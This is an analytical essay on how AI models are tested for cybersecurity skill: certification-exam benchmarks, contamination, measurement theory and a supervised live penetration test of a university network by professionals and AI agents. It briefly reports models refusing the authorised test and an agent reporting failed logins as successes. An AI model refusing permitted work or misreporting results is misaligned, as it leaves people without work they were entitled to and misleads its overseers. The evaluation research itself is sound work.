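Researchers soon moved to longer written tests. According to *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026), Tann and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that language models could pass Cisco certification exams. But *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates* (Keppler, Kunz and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Tann's questions aren't public and came from outdated exams. It used 100 questions from each of two newer Cisco exams, and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently got at least 80% right.

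CyberCertBench, from April 2026, extends this to 45 models and 437 certification questions in four sets:

- 200 questions on Cisco networking and security
- 141 on Fortinet NSE, which covers how to configure the firewalls and other products of the security company Fortinet
- 53 on IEC 62443, a standard for securing industrial control systems such as those in power stations and water works
- 43 on general concepts in industrial security, from another Fortinet exam

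The questions came from sites that collect exam questions, including ExamTopics and Free Braindumps. Keppler and colleagues removed duplicates and reviewed every question and answer by hand, correcting or dropping the doubtful ones. They gave each model five worked examples before each question. When a question had several right options, the model got credit only if it chose all of them and no others.

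They assumed a pass mark of 80%. These are the results for some of the better-known models:

| Model | Cisco | Industrial concepts | IEC 62443 | Fortinet products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.8% | 86.5% | 68.3% | 58.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 83.7% | 81.1% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 82.0% | 79.1% | 77.4% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | 86.0% | 73.6% | 61.7% |
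| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 88.4% | 69.8% | 53.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 89.5% | 76.7% | 73.6% | 62.4% |

Fourteen of the 45 models reached 80% on the Cisco questions. The best score on Fortinet's products was 62.4%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on IEC 62443, answering 43 of 53 questions correctly (81.1%), the minimum needed to reach 80%. DeepSeek v3 got 41. With so few questions and so many models, I wouldn't draw any conclusions from which one came first.

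The newest models in the table date from 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since, so today's models may score higher on the Fortinet and IEC questions. The Cisco scores had already levelled off somewhat, with GPT-5 doing no better than GPT-4o.

Keppler and colleagues attribute the pattern to how specialised the knowledge is. Far more web pages cover general networking than the clauses of an industrial standard or the order in which a Fortinet firewall applies its rules. That explanation seems plausible. To find out what makes individual questions hard, they also had GPT-5 write descriptions of easy, medium and hard questions, then use them to sort questions it hadn't seen. The best descriptions scored 39% on average on a standard measure of accuracy, against 33% for random guessing, so they explain very little about why some questions are harder than others.

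CyberCertBench also leaves out questions with images and drag-and-drop questions, both of which appear on real exams. Leaving out the image questions probably doesn't matter much, because in the 2024 study GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well on 85 Cisco questions with images as on the text-only ones. That study also dropped most drag-and-drop questions.

The benchmark's easier questions don't separate models well. Keppler and colleagues gave the questions to three small models of three or four billion parameters (the largest models have hundreds of billions or more). At least two of the three got 109 of the 200 Cisco questions right. On CyberMetric80, an 80-question security quiz included for comparison, GPT-3.5 scored 95% and GPT-5 scored 97.5%, a gap of two questions. GPT-3.5 broke into only one practice machine in 2023. The version in this study may be a later one, but a model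 can clearly get a near-perfect score on a general security quiz and still be very weak at hands-on work.

### Is 80% a human score?

Keppler and colleagues call the 80% line a human expert baseline and conclude that the best models have reached human expert level in general networking and IT security. But they didn't give the questions to any humans. They took 80% as typical of professional certifications and treated it as the minimum expected of a certified person.

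A pass mark is a decision about how much is enough on one particular exam, and it only makes sense for questions of that exam's difficulty. The Rasch model from the CISSP's adaptive exam shows how much this matters. Someone who would get exactly 80% on the real exam has an ability about 1.39 units above the difficulty of a typical question. If we give them questions one unit harder, their chance of a right answer is

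1 / (1 + e^−0.39) ≈ 0.60

and with questions one unit easier it is about 0.92. So the same borderline candidate could score 60% or 92%, depending on which questions ended up in the benchmark.

The questions on these sites may well be harder than those on the real exams, because users tend to share the ones they found difficult or surprising, as Keppler and colleagues acknowledge. If the Fortinet questions were one unit harder than the exam, the 62.4% score would be a pass. If the Cisco questions were easier than the exam, some of the 14 passes would be fails. We don't know whether either set is harder or easier than its exam.

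Even a correct pass mark would only be the lowest score a successful candidate could get. The average certified engineer presumably scored higher on exam day and might score lower three years later, so 80% is not the average score at either time.

Some exams come with better thresholds. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, which tested models on the privacy technology exam CIPT, used several cut-offs, the highest being 83.3% for a "definite pass". *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 both got 92.2%. That is comfortably above the line, though still not a comparison with people who answered the same questions. (In Noever and Ciolino's study the much older GPT-3 scored 100% on the CIPT, which says more about tiny question sets than about GPT-3.)

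GPT-5 got 75 of the 141 Fortinet questions right and GPT-3.5 got 73, which is strange for two models that otherwise differ so much in ability. Both may lack the same obscure product knowledge, some answers in the key may still be wrong, or the all-or-nothing marking may hide a real difference. I would most like to see a few dozen certified Fortinet engineers take the same questions under the same marking rules. If the engineers scored 90%, the models would be missing something that professionals know, but if the engineers scored about 60%, the problem would be in the test.

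### Had the models already seen the questions?

The certification questions in these studies were on the public web, where developers collect training text for language models. The models may therefore have been trained on the questions, a problem called contamination. It is similar to candidates studying brain dumps, except that a model can pick up leaked questions without anyone intending to cheat.

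Contamination seems quite likely. Dump sites post exam questions, Noever and Ciolino released their benchmark openly in 2023, and the 2024 study published its Cisco questions. CyberCertBench's questions are available only to researchers who ask, but the originals are still on the web. Keppler and colleagues report no contamination check for the new benchmark.

Test questions are also hard to remove from training data. Copies of a new benchmark soon appear in code repositories, forums and other datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), so developers struggle to exclude them all. Deleting exact copies may not be enough. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of a question can still point a model to the answer. Exam-sharing sites probably contain many such discussions,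 since their users argue about which answer is right.

How much could this have raised the Cisco scores? Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the questions and always gets those right, and answers the rest with accuracy a. Its score is then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.5%, so it would have to have memorised more than 57% of the questions for its accuracy on the rest to be below 80%. DeepSeek v3 scored 82% and would have to have memorised only about 10%. Contamination could therefore easily explain the narrow passes, but it would have to be severe to explain the best ones.

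The Fortinet scores are some evidence against severe contamination, because those questions came from the same kind of site, and a model that had memorised everything on the dump sites would score far above 62%. But Cisco's exams are older and more popular, so people have probably copied their questions more widely. We can't tell from the scores alone whether a model memorised the most copied questions or learned networking from ordinary web pages, because either would lead it to do well on Cisco and badly on Fortinet.

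### Reworded and new questions

Rewording a question without changing its content is one way to separate memory from knowledge, since a model that knows the subject should do as well as before. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried this in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* with MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

They first searched the web for nine questions from each subject. They flagged a question if the search results contained the right answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. In Computer Security they flagged three of the nine, or 33%, compared with 13.8% across all subjects. Nine questions is a tiny sample, and a question's presence on the web doesn't prove that a model trained on it.

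In the rewording experiment, six models answered 100 questions from six other subjects, including law, history and college computer science. Their average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original wording to 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that described key people or things instead of naming them. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each lost about 14 percentage points on the paraphrases.

This result is consistent with memorisation, but I would be cautious about that explanation. GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, did better on them than on the original questions. Indirect wording can also make a question harder even for someone who has never seen it before. And DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, scored only 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing, so I suspect a problem in how the experiment collected or marked its answers.

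Reddy M and Karmakar also hid a word of the question, or one of the wrong options, and asked the models to fill it in. From this, they count 72.5% of the questions as memorised. That figure is surely too high, because they compare the missing-word results with random guesses from the whole vocabulary, and a fluent reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

The evidence from security questions is less direct. In the 2024 Cisco study, Keppler and colleagues suspected that Qwen 2, Phi 3 and Mistral Large 2 had overfitted to MMLU's Computer Security questions, because their scores there were inconsistent with their scores on the Cisco exams. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 were more consistent. The researchers hoped the Cisco questions would be less contaminated than MMLU because fewer people use them as a benchmark. Another possible explanation for the mismatch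 is that general knowledge of computer security doesn't tell you how Cisco's equipment behaves.

Other researchers now reword questions before they use them. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) started with 1,413 multiple-choice questions from five websites, kept the 124 that were about software security, and paraphrased all of them. *AICrypto* (2025) rewrote 135 cryptography questions and then searched the web for them. At most 12 overlapped substantially with the closest page it found. Rewording makes it harder for a model to recall a memorised answer from a question's wording, but the model may still recognise the idea behind the question.

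*AICrypto* also offers some evidence against memorisation. Besides the written questions, it includes 150 capture-the-flag challenges, hands-on puzzles in which the player recovers a hidden piece of text, much like the proof files in the OSCP. Official solutions to 85 of them were online. If models were relying on memory, they should have done better on those 85, but they tended to do worse. However, the two groups of challenges may not have been equally hard, since organisers might be more likely to publish solutions to the difficult ones.

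Many people who test AI on hands-on tasks still take contamination seriously. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, calls it a problem for every benchmark in the field. It describes one project, CHECKMATE, that avoids HackTheBox machines because so many people have published walkthroughs for them. Some of the 13 machines in the PentestGPT experiment came from HackTheBox. If GPT-3.5's training data included walkthroughs for these machines, the walkthroughs didn't help it much, perhaps because it couldn't keep track of a long attack even after training on the steps. A model better at carrying out long plans could benefit much more from the same walkthrough.

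## Why can the same score mean different things for a person and a model?

Exam boards disqualify candidates who cheat, however high their marks. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* uses this to illustrate that, on any test, a score is meaningless by itself and matters only for what people can infer from it.

An employer who sees a security certificate infers from the holder's correct answers that they know the subject, and infers from that knowledge that they can do the work. Leaked questions make the first inference unreliable. The second can be wrong even when every question is new, and it is much less reliable for a language model than for a person.

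An exam can test only a small part of what a job needs, so anyone relying on the score has to assume that the rest comes with it. No CISSP question checks whether a candidate can read a long screen of output, notice that a command has failed or keep going after the fifth failure. Nearly everyone who has learned enough to pass can do these things, because people usually gain knowledge and skill together. A model learns largely from text, so it could have an expert's knowledge but far less of the skill. GPT-3.5 scored 95% on a security quiz, but on practice machines it kept losing track of what it had already found.

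*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from mathematics. The AIME, an American competition exam, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. They can safely assume that a person who solves such hard problems could also multiply larger numbers. Language models have struggled with large numbers, so a model's high AIME score wouldn't predict how well it handles them.

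### A pass that changes nothing

Suppose 100 people take a written exam, and 60 of them are skilled at the job. If 90% of the skilled people and 30% of the unskilled people pass, then 54 skilled and 12 unskilled people earn a certificate, so 82% of those who passed are skilled. An employer choosing at random from all 100 would have a 60% chance of finding someone skilled, so the exam helps a good deal.

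Now suppose 100 models take the same exam, and again 60 are skilled. Skilled and unskilled models both pass 98% of the time, because all of them were trained on the textbooks. About 98 models pass, and about 59 of those are skilled. That is still 60%, so the exam hasn't helped identify the skilled models.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds of skill after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of the skilled / pass rate of the unskilled)

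The odds before the exam are 60 to 40, or 1.5. For people, the ratio of pass rates is 3, so a pass raises the odds to 4.5, or a probability of 82%. For models, the ratio is 1, so a pass leaves the odds at 1.5. Because only the ratio affects the odds, the 98% pass rate in this example is no evidence of skill, even though it is higher than 90%.

These numbers are invented, and there seem to be no published figures for real models. To get them, researchers would need certification scores and a reliable measure of hands-on skill for many models.

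### Measurement invariance

Psychologists would say that the exam in this example lacks measurement invariance, the condition that a given score means the same thing in every group that takes the test. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state the formal definition:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the trait the test should measure, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. Under the equation, test-takers with the same true level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. In the example, an unskilled person has a 30% chance of passing and an unskilled model has a 98% chance, so the result depends heavily on the group.

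Whether a score means the same thing for a person and a model depends on what the test is supposed to measure. An exam might measure knowledge equally well in both, but still fail as a measure of skill because people and models differ in how much skill comes with that knowledge.

Nobody can observe a trait directly, so researchers test for invariance by looking at patterns in the answers. The usual method assumes that the score on question i has this form:

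Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The loading λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, αᵢ is a starting level and εᵢ is noise. Researchers estimate these numbers separately for each group and compare them. If the loadings differ, the question is a better sign of the trait in one group than in the other. If the loadings match but the starting levels differ, the question is easier for one group at the same level of the trait, so comparing the groups' average scores would be misleading.

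Sühr and colleagues compared answers to a personality questionnaire from 470 people and 100 runs of GPT-4. One statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is meant to reflect open-mindedness. Its loading, which measures how strongly the answers are related to that trait, was 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

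This illustration is clear, but it is weak evidence about security exams because personality is very different from knowledge of networks. The differences between 100 runs of one model also come mostly from randomness in how it chooses words, whereas the human figures come from 470 different people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide closer evidence in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*. They wrote 1,996 multiple-choice questions from published solutions to hacking puzzles, then made a second version of each question by removing the options. Five language models answered all the questions in both versions, and five students who take part in hacking competitions answered a sample.

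If both versions measured the same thing in people and models, removing the options should make the questions harder by about the same amount for everyone. The Rasch model gives a way to check. A share p of right answers corresponds to a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)) between ability and difficulty, and the last column shows how much this fell:

| Who answered | With options | Without options | Fall on the Rasch scale |
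| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 63% | 33% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% | 52% | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 35% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 51% | 1.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79% | 30% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 37% | 2.4 |

All five models' scores fell more than the students' did when the answer options were removed. Llama 3 beat the students by 24 percentage points with options, but by only four without them. The options apparently helped the models more, perhaps because a model trained on a great deal of text can recognise a right answer that it wouldn't have produced. The difference remains after the usual correction for guessing, so lucky guesses don't explain it.

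Five students are too few for a firm conclusion, though. The researchers marked the students' open answers by hand and used another language model to mark the models' answers, so the standards may have differed. The students also had only about a minute per question, which probably lowered their scores most on the open questions. If so, the true difference between people and models is larger than the table shows.

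### The case against human exams

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?*, an MIT researcher found that the comparison may have been with people who had already failed the exam at least once. NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes the researcher Martinez as saying that GPT-4 did particularly badly on the essays compared with practising lawyers. Essays are closer to lawyers' everyday work than multiple-choice questions are.

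In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) had objected to the whole comparison between people and models. Their first concern was that GPT-4 might have memorised test problems. Its training data ended in September 2021, and on the programming contest site Codeforces it regularly solved easy problems from before September 5, 2021, but none from after September 12. Given only the title of an old problem, it could produce a link to the contest.

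Their second argument applies even if no questions leaked. Memorisation is a matter of degree, and a model that has read thousands of similar questions can answer a new one with much shallower reasoning than a person would need. Bar exam questions also resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's daily work, so training on exam questions of any kind will make a model look more useful than it is. And professional exams overemphasise subject knowledge, which language models are good at.

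The Codeforces evidence is strong, but it concerns programming problems. Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't repeat the check on the professional exams because they couldn't sort those questions by date. They also mention a business school question that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got wrong after someone changed a few details. A reader who tried it on GPT-4 reported a correct answer every time. Models have improved so much since then that "shallow reasoning" is no longer a good general description of them. But the argument applies to strong models too. If one model reasons its way to an answer and another recalls something similar, they get the same mark, and an employer can't tell from the exam which one reasoned.

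Sühr and colleagues go further and argue that people should stop using human tests on AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a zero wouldn't mean the robot is dead. They think researchers should first work out which traits distinguish AI models from one another and then build tests for those traits.

The heart rate analogy works best for personality and intelligence, which psychologists define by how people differ. It works less well for practical security skills, because an examiner can check whether an agent has gained control of a machine without a theory of the agent's mind. The objection is therefore much stronger against a written exam, where the answers are only a sign of the skill being tested, than against a task that is itself part of the job.

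Test builders could meet some of these objections by checking their tests, but many don't. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The experts assessed construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of it, and only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% took material from human exams or other existing sources.

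A benchmark could still be good without such evidence. The review also covers only papers from academic conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out many tests that AI companies run themselves. Even so, the figures show that people often reuse exam questions without checking whether the scores predict anything outside the exam.

### Scores that rise together

A written test might still be useful for comparing models with each other, even if it can't compare models with people. Sühr and colleagues accept this, citing research on image recognition in which rebuilding a test set changed the programs' scores but hardly changed their ranking. They add that such rankings are stable only among programs trained on the same data, which is rarely true of language models from different companies.

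Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Under the bell-curve assumption used for people, a correlation of about 0.68 means two randomly chosen models will come in the same order on both tests about 74% of the time. The military's written and hands-on tests correlated at 0.47, so the equivalent figure for two people is 66%.

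A single factor, roughly a model's overall strength, explained about half of the variation in scores in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, nearly 80% across 77 models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), and 75% across 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). In people, one factor usually explains 40% to 60% of the variation in cognitive test scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

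Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models ranked in much the same order on knowledge tests and reasoning tests. Knowledge tests correlated about as strongly with reasoning tests as with each other. So a cheap knowledge test may reasonably stand in for a reasoning test. But the study included only tasks that a model completes in a single reply, so its results don't cover tasks like attacking a machine.

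Part of the correlation also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of two parts. One depends only on the model's generation, is the same on both tests, and has variance V. The other is unrelated between the tests and has variance 1. The two tests then correlate at V / (V + 1). If the sample runs from the earliest models to the latest, V might be 3 and the correlation 0.75. Among models released in the same few months, V might be 0.25 and the correlation 0.20. This is range restriction again, and it matters because people usually want to compare current models.

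Krakauer's figures fit this explanation. The average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 0.43 among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a decline. Some of the benchmarks were also close to saturation by then. Krakauer defines saturation as the point where the spread of scores among models of the same period falls towards zero, so a saturated test can't rank those models.

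General security quizzes seem to have reached that point. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, gave the same models two multiple-choice tests, CyberMetric and SecEval, and a set of 35 hands-on hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench:

| Model | CyberMetric | SecEval | Cybench puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 31% |
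| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 28% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 10% |

The models' CyberMetric scores fall within two percentage points of each other, but the best model on the puzzles solved three times as many as the worst. SecEval scores vary more, but the top scorer, alias0, solved fewer than half as many puzzles as alias1. Both alias models belong to the researchers' own company, which might bias a comparison with GPT-5 but not a comparison between the two. Four models are too few for a useful estimate of the correlation, but the results do show that models with nearly identical quiz scores can differ widely in hands-on ability.

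How reliable the correlation is also depends on its cause. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a high knowledge score is a sign of skill in any model. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. A company could then raise a model's knowledge score without raising its practical skill, by training it on certification questions and little else.

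Epoch found slight evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the next pattern in the scores was that some models were good at acting through tools but relatively weak at maths and vision. Most of these were Claude models from Anthropic, which has concentrated on tool use. The pattern was only borderline significant.

Scores on different benchmarks are correlated, which is enough to justify using a written test as a first screen. The test can flag models that are far behind, as long as their developers haven't trained them for it. It is a poor way to choose between leading models because their scores are too close together.

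### Is a fail more informative than a pass?

When nearly every model passes an exam, a fail is informative only if skilled and unskilled models fail at different rates. In the earlier example, they failed equally often. Suppose instead that 98% of skilled models and 90% of unskilled ones pass. A pass then raises the chance that a model is skilled only from 60% to 62%, but a fail lowers it to 23%, because unskilled models are five times as likely to fail. However, only about five models in 100 fail, so the exam rarely provides this stronger evidence.

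An exam full of obscure facts works differently, because a pass is stronger evidence than a fail. Say 40% of skilled models pass and 20% of unskilled ones. A pass raises the chance that a model is skilled from 60% to 75%, while a fail lowers it only to 53%. Most skilled models fail such an exam because they can do the job without having memorised the facts.

This second case is realistic for agents, which are models that act through tools. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that professionals have internet access at work. Many agents have it too. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepRed, a hands-on benchmark with an option to let agents search the web. No model scored above 62.4% on CyberCertBench's questions about Fortinet's security products, but an agent that can open the manuals may not need to remember which menu a setting is in.

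Several studies suggest that help of this kind makes a large difference. Ji and colleagues gave an agent a searchable library of hacking knowledge and better tools, and the number of puzzles it solved rose from 39 to 73 out of 100. They added both at the same time, so this doesn't show how much the library contributed. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) used 11,050 multiple-choice questions to find gaps in models' knowledge. Filling those gaps corrected up to 84% of a model's earlier mistakes on security tasks. Failing a knowledge test can therefore reveal a real weakness that is fairly easy to fix.

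Looking things up only helps an agent that realises what it needs to know. Someone who has forgotten a command can find it in seconds, but may never think to search for a type of weakness they don't recognise. Failing on the basics is therefore more worrying than failing on product details. The questions that Ji and colleagues asked without answer options come close to testing this recognition, and even GPT-4o got only about half of them right.

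Failures on hands-on tests can be misleading too. When Ji and colleagues read the logs of earlier experiments, they found that many agents had failed because they lacked a software library and couldn't install it. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) compares several hacking benchmarks and reports that adding a scaffold improved results more than moving to the next generation of models. A model's failure without tools is therefore little evidence of what it could do with them.

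Testers can investigate a model's failure much more thoroughly than a person's. They can install the missing library and rerun the same test, and the model won't remember the first attempt unless they let it. They can also run the test many times. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a model's highest scores came from answers it was unlikely to give, so a single attempt would usually have missed that it could do the tasks. A model that solves a task on 1% of its attempts will almost certainly fail a single trial but has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100.

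## What happened when professionals and AI agents tested the same live network?

Most comparisons between people and AI models use exam questions or puzzles. In December 2025, researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI reported one on a real network in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers built one of the agents themselves, using a new scaffold called ARTEMIS.

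### How the study worked

The researchers found volunteers through word of mouth, security communities and professional organisations. They asked the volunteers about their education, certifications and published vulnerabilities, then chose ten and paid each $2,000. Each participant got a student-level account and a machine with the usual attack tools, and had four days to do up to ten hours of active work. The researchers told them to test the network as they would for a client.

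The agents worked from the same kind of machine. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor model divides the job into tasks and hands them to sub-agents, with up to eight running at once in this study. Another component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, ARTEMIS summarises the work and starts a new session, so it can run for many hours. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other switched between five supervisor models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Claude Sonnet 4 running the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

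Testing a network that people depend on is risky, because even a heavy scan can knock out a service. The university's rules banned destructive actions. A researcher watched each agent throughout and could stop the program, shut down its machine or cut its connection. The university's IT staff also watched the logs. No person or agent did anything unsafe or went outside the agreed addresses, and the university fixed the weaknesses before the study was published.

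### How the scoring worked

Each valid finding earned 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 points for severity, plus points for technical complexity. The complexity points depend on how hard the weakness was to detect (D) and to exploit (E), each on a ten-point scale:

- If the tester exploited the weakness: D + E
- If the tester only confirmed that it was there: D − 0.2 × E

The lowest-scoring professional, P7, for example, earned 25.4 points from three findings. P7 got into some devices through a factory-set login, which was critical and easy (3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points), and found accounts on them with too much power (3 + 3 + 3 = 9). P7 also confirmed, but didn't exploit, a remote-access service with no password. That one was easy to detect but hard to exploit, so it earned 2 − 1.6 + 2 = 2.4 points.

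Oddly, the scoring rule gives testers who confirm a weakness without exploiting it fewer points the harder it is to exploit. It also doesn't deduct points for false reports. The researchers deliberately rewarded complexity, although penetration tests usually give priority to whatever an attacker could exploit most easily.

### The results

The table sets each professional's certifications beside their score. The certifications starting with G come from GIAC, and CASP and PenTest+ from CompTIA.

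| Tester | Certifications or models | Valid reports | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | OSCP and seven others from OffSec | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS | Five supervisor models, Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| P2 | CRTO, GSE, GCPN, GMOB, GICSP | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| P4 | CRTO, CASP, PenTest+, GRID, GCIP, GICSP, GWAPT | 13 of 13 | 85.8 |
| P5 | OSCP, CBBH, CPTS | 7 of 7 | 68.4 |
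| P3 | OSCP | 7 of 7 | 65.0 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| P8 | CRTO | 4 of 4 | 53.0 |
| P9 | OSWE, AWS Security Specialty | 5 of 6 | 48.0 |
| P10 | CRTO | 6 of 6 | 39.0 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| P6 | OSCP | 3 of 4 | 26.4 |
| P7 | OSCP, PenTest+ | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. The researchers built ARTEMIS and also wrote the scoring rule, but its high rank doesn't depend much on the rule's details. It would still rank second on severity points alone and third on complexity points alone.

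ARTEMIS's lead over P2 is less secure. About 82% of its reports were valid, compared with 97% of the professionals' combined reports. A penalty of slightly more than 2.6 points per false report would have put ARTEMIS behind P2, who made no false reports.

Three other agents scored zero. The models in Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck at an early stage. ARTEMIS had no refusals with the same models, so these zeros are not evidence of what the models could do.

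The abstract compares a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which outscored five of the ten professionals. The mixed version, which came second, cost $59 an hour, about what a US penetration tester earns on average. Over ten hours, the cost per valid finding was roughly $30 for the GPT-5 version, $66 for the mixed version and $87 for the average professional at $60 an hour. These figures exclude the cost of the people who watched the agents.

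### Similar scores, different skills

The professionals and ARTEMIS often earned their points in different ways. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS couldn't operate the page properly, so it reported some minor faults in the same product and moved on. It also reported failed logins as successful because the server sent back a normal-looking response, though a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once that the login page had come back.

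Working from a command line helped ARTEMIS elsewhere. According to the researchers, modern browsers would not load the login page of one old server, so no professional got into it, but both versions of ARTEMIS did.

The researchers then checked whether the GPT-5 version could find four weaknesses that it had missed. They gave it hints at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each attempt. It succeeded in eight of the 20 attempts and found each weakness at least once. The researchers concluded that it had mainly failed to recognise promising leads, rather than lacking the skill to carry out the attacks. Exams only partly test the ability to recognise leads, since an OSCP candidate already knows that every machine has a way in.

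### Did certifications predict the scores?

The study's five OSCP holders averaged 59.3 points, and the other five professionals averaged 63.2. OSCP holders had both the highest and the lowest scores of the ten. Because the groups were so small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 49 points lower for OSCP holders to 41 points higher, so the study can't show whether holding the OSCP predicts performance.

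The results also don't allow a comparison of written and practical exams. All ten professionals held a certificate with a practical exam, since the five without an OSCP had the CRTO or the OSWE. None listed a CISSP, but four also held certificates based mainly on questions. Those four averaged 62.3 points, against 60.5 for the other six.

The number of certificates looks like a much better predictor. It correlates with the score at 0.86, or 0.76 without P1, who had scouted the network's public side before getting the study's machine. This is still weak evidence, because people with many certificates probably also have more experience and enthusiasm, and with several ways to sort ten people, some striking pattern may well appear by chance. Participants' own ratings of their hacking skill correlate with their scores at 0.62, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a group this small.

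Even a useful exam would probably look useless in this study. If the exam's true validity were 0.33, the average for work samples across occupations, a study of ten people would have only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting it. The researchers also chose the participants partly for their credentials, which narrows the range further. The score comes from ten hours on one network, and the same people might have ranked differently on another.

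### One model in different scaffolds

The study's most useful result for testing AI comes from running the same model, GPT-5, with two scaffolds, ARTEMIS and the simpler CyAgent. On Cybench's hacking-competition tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent. Those percentages fit 18 and 17 tasks out of 37, and the researchers attributed the difference to chance. On the live network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent.

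The two scaffolds did about equally well on Cybench, but not on the live network. A Cybench task gives the agent one target and one hidden piece of text to find, so the agent knows where to look and when it has finished. On a network of 8,000 machines, it has to work out both for itself. CyAgent declared itself finished in just under two hours and Codex in under 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS kept starting new sessions. The researchers say ARTEMIS improves a model's planning and follow-through but doesn't add to its security knowledge. PentestGPT helped GPT-4 in much the same way in 2023.

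The size of the gap is uncertain because each agent had only one scored run. More than half of ARTEMIS's 53.2 points came from two servers that still had their factory passwords, worth 14 points each. Without them it would have scored 25.2, only about six points ahead of CyAgent. But the same model, GPT-5, scored 38.6 in Codex and zero in MAPTA and Incalmo, so the scaffold clearly made a difference, and calling any of these results GPT-5's score is misleading.

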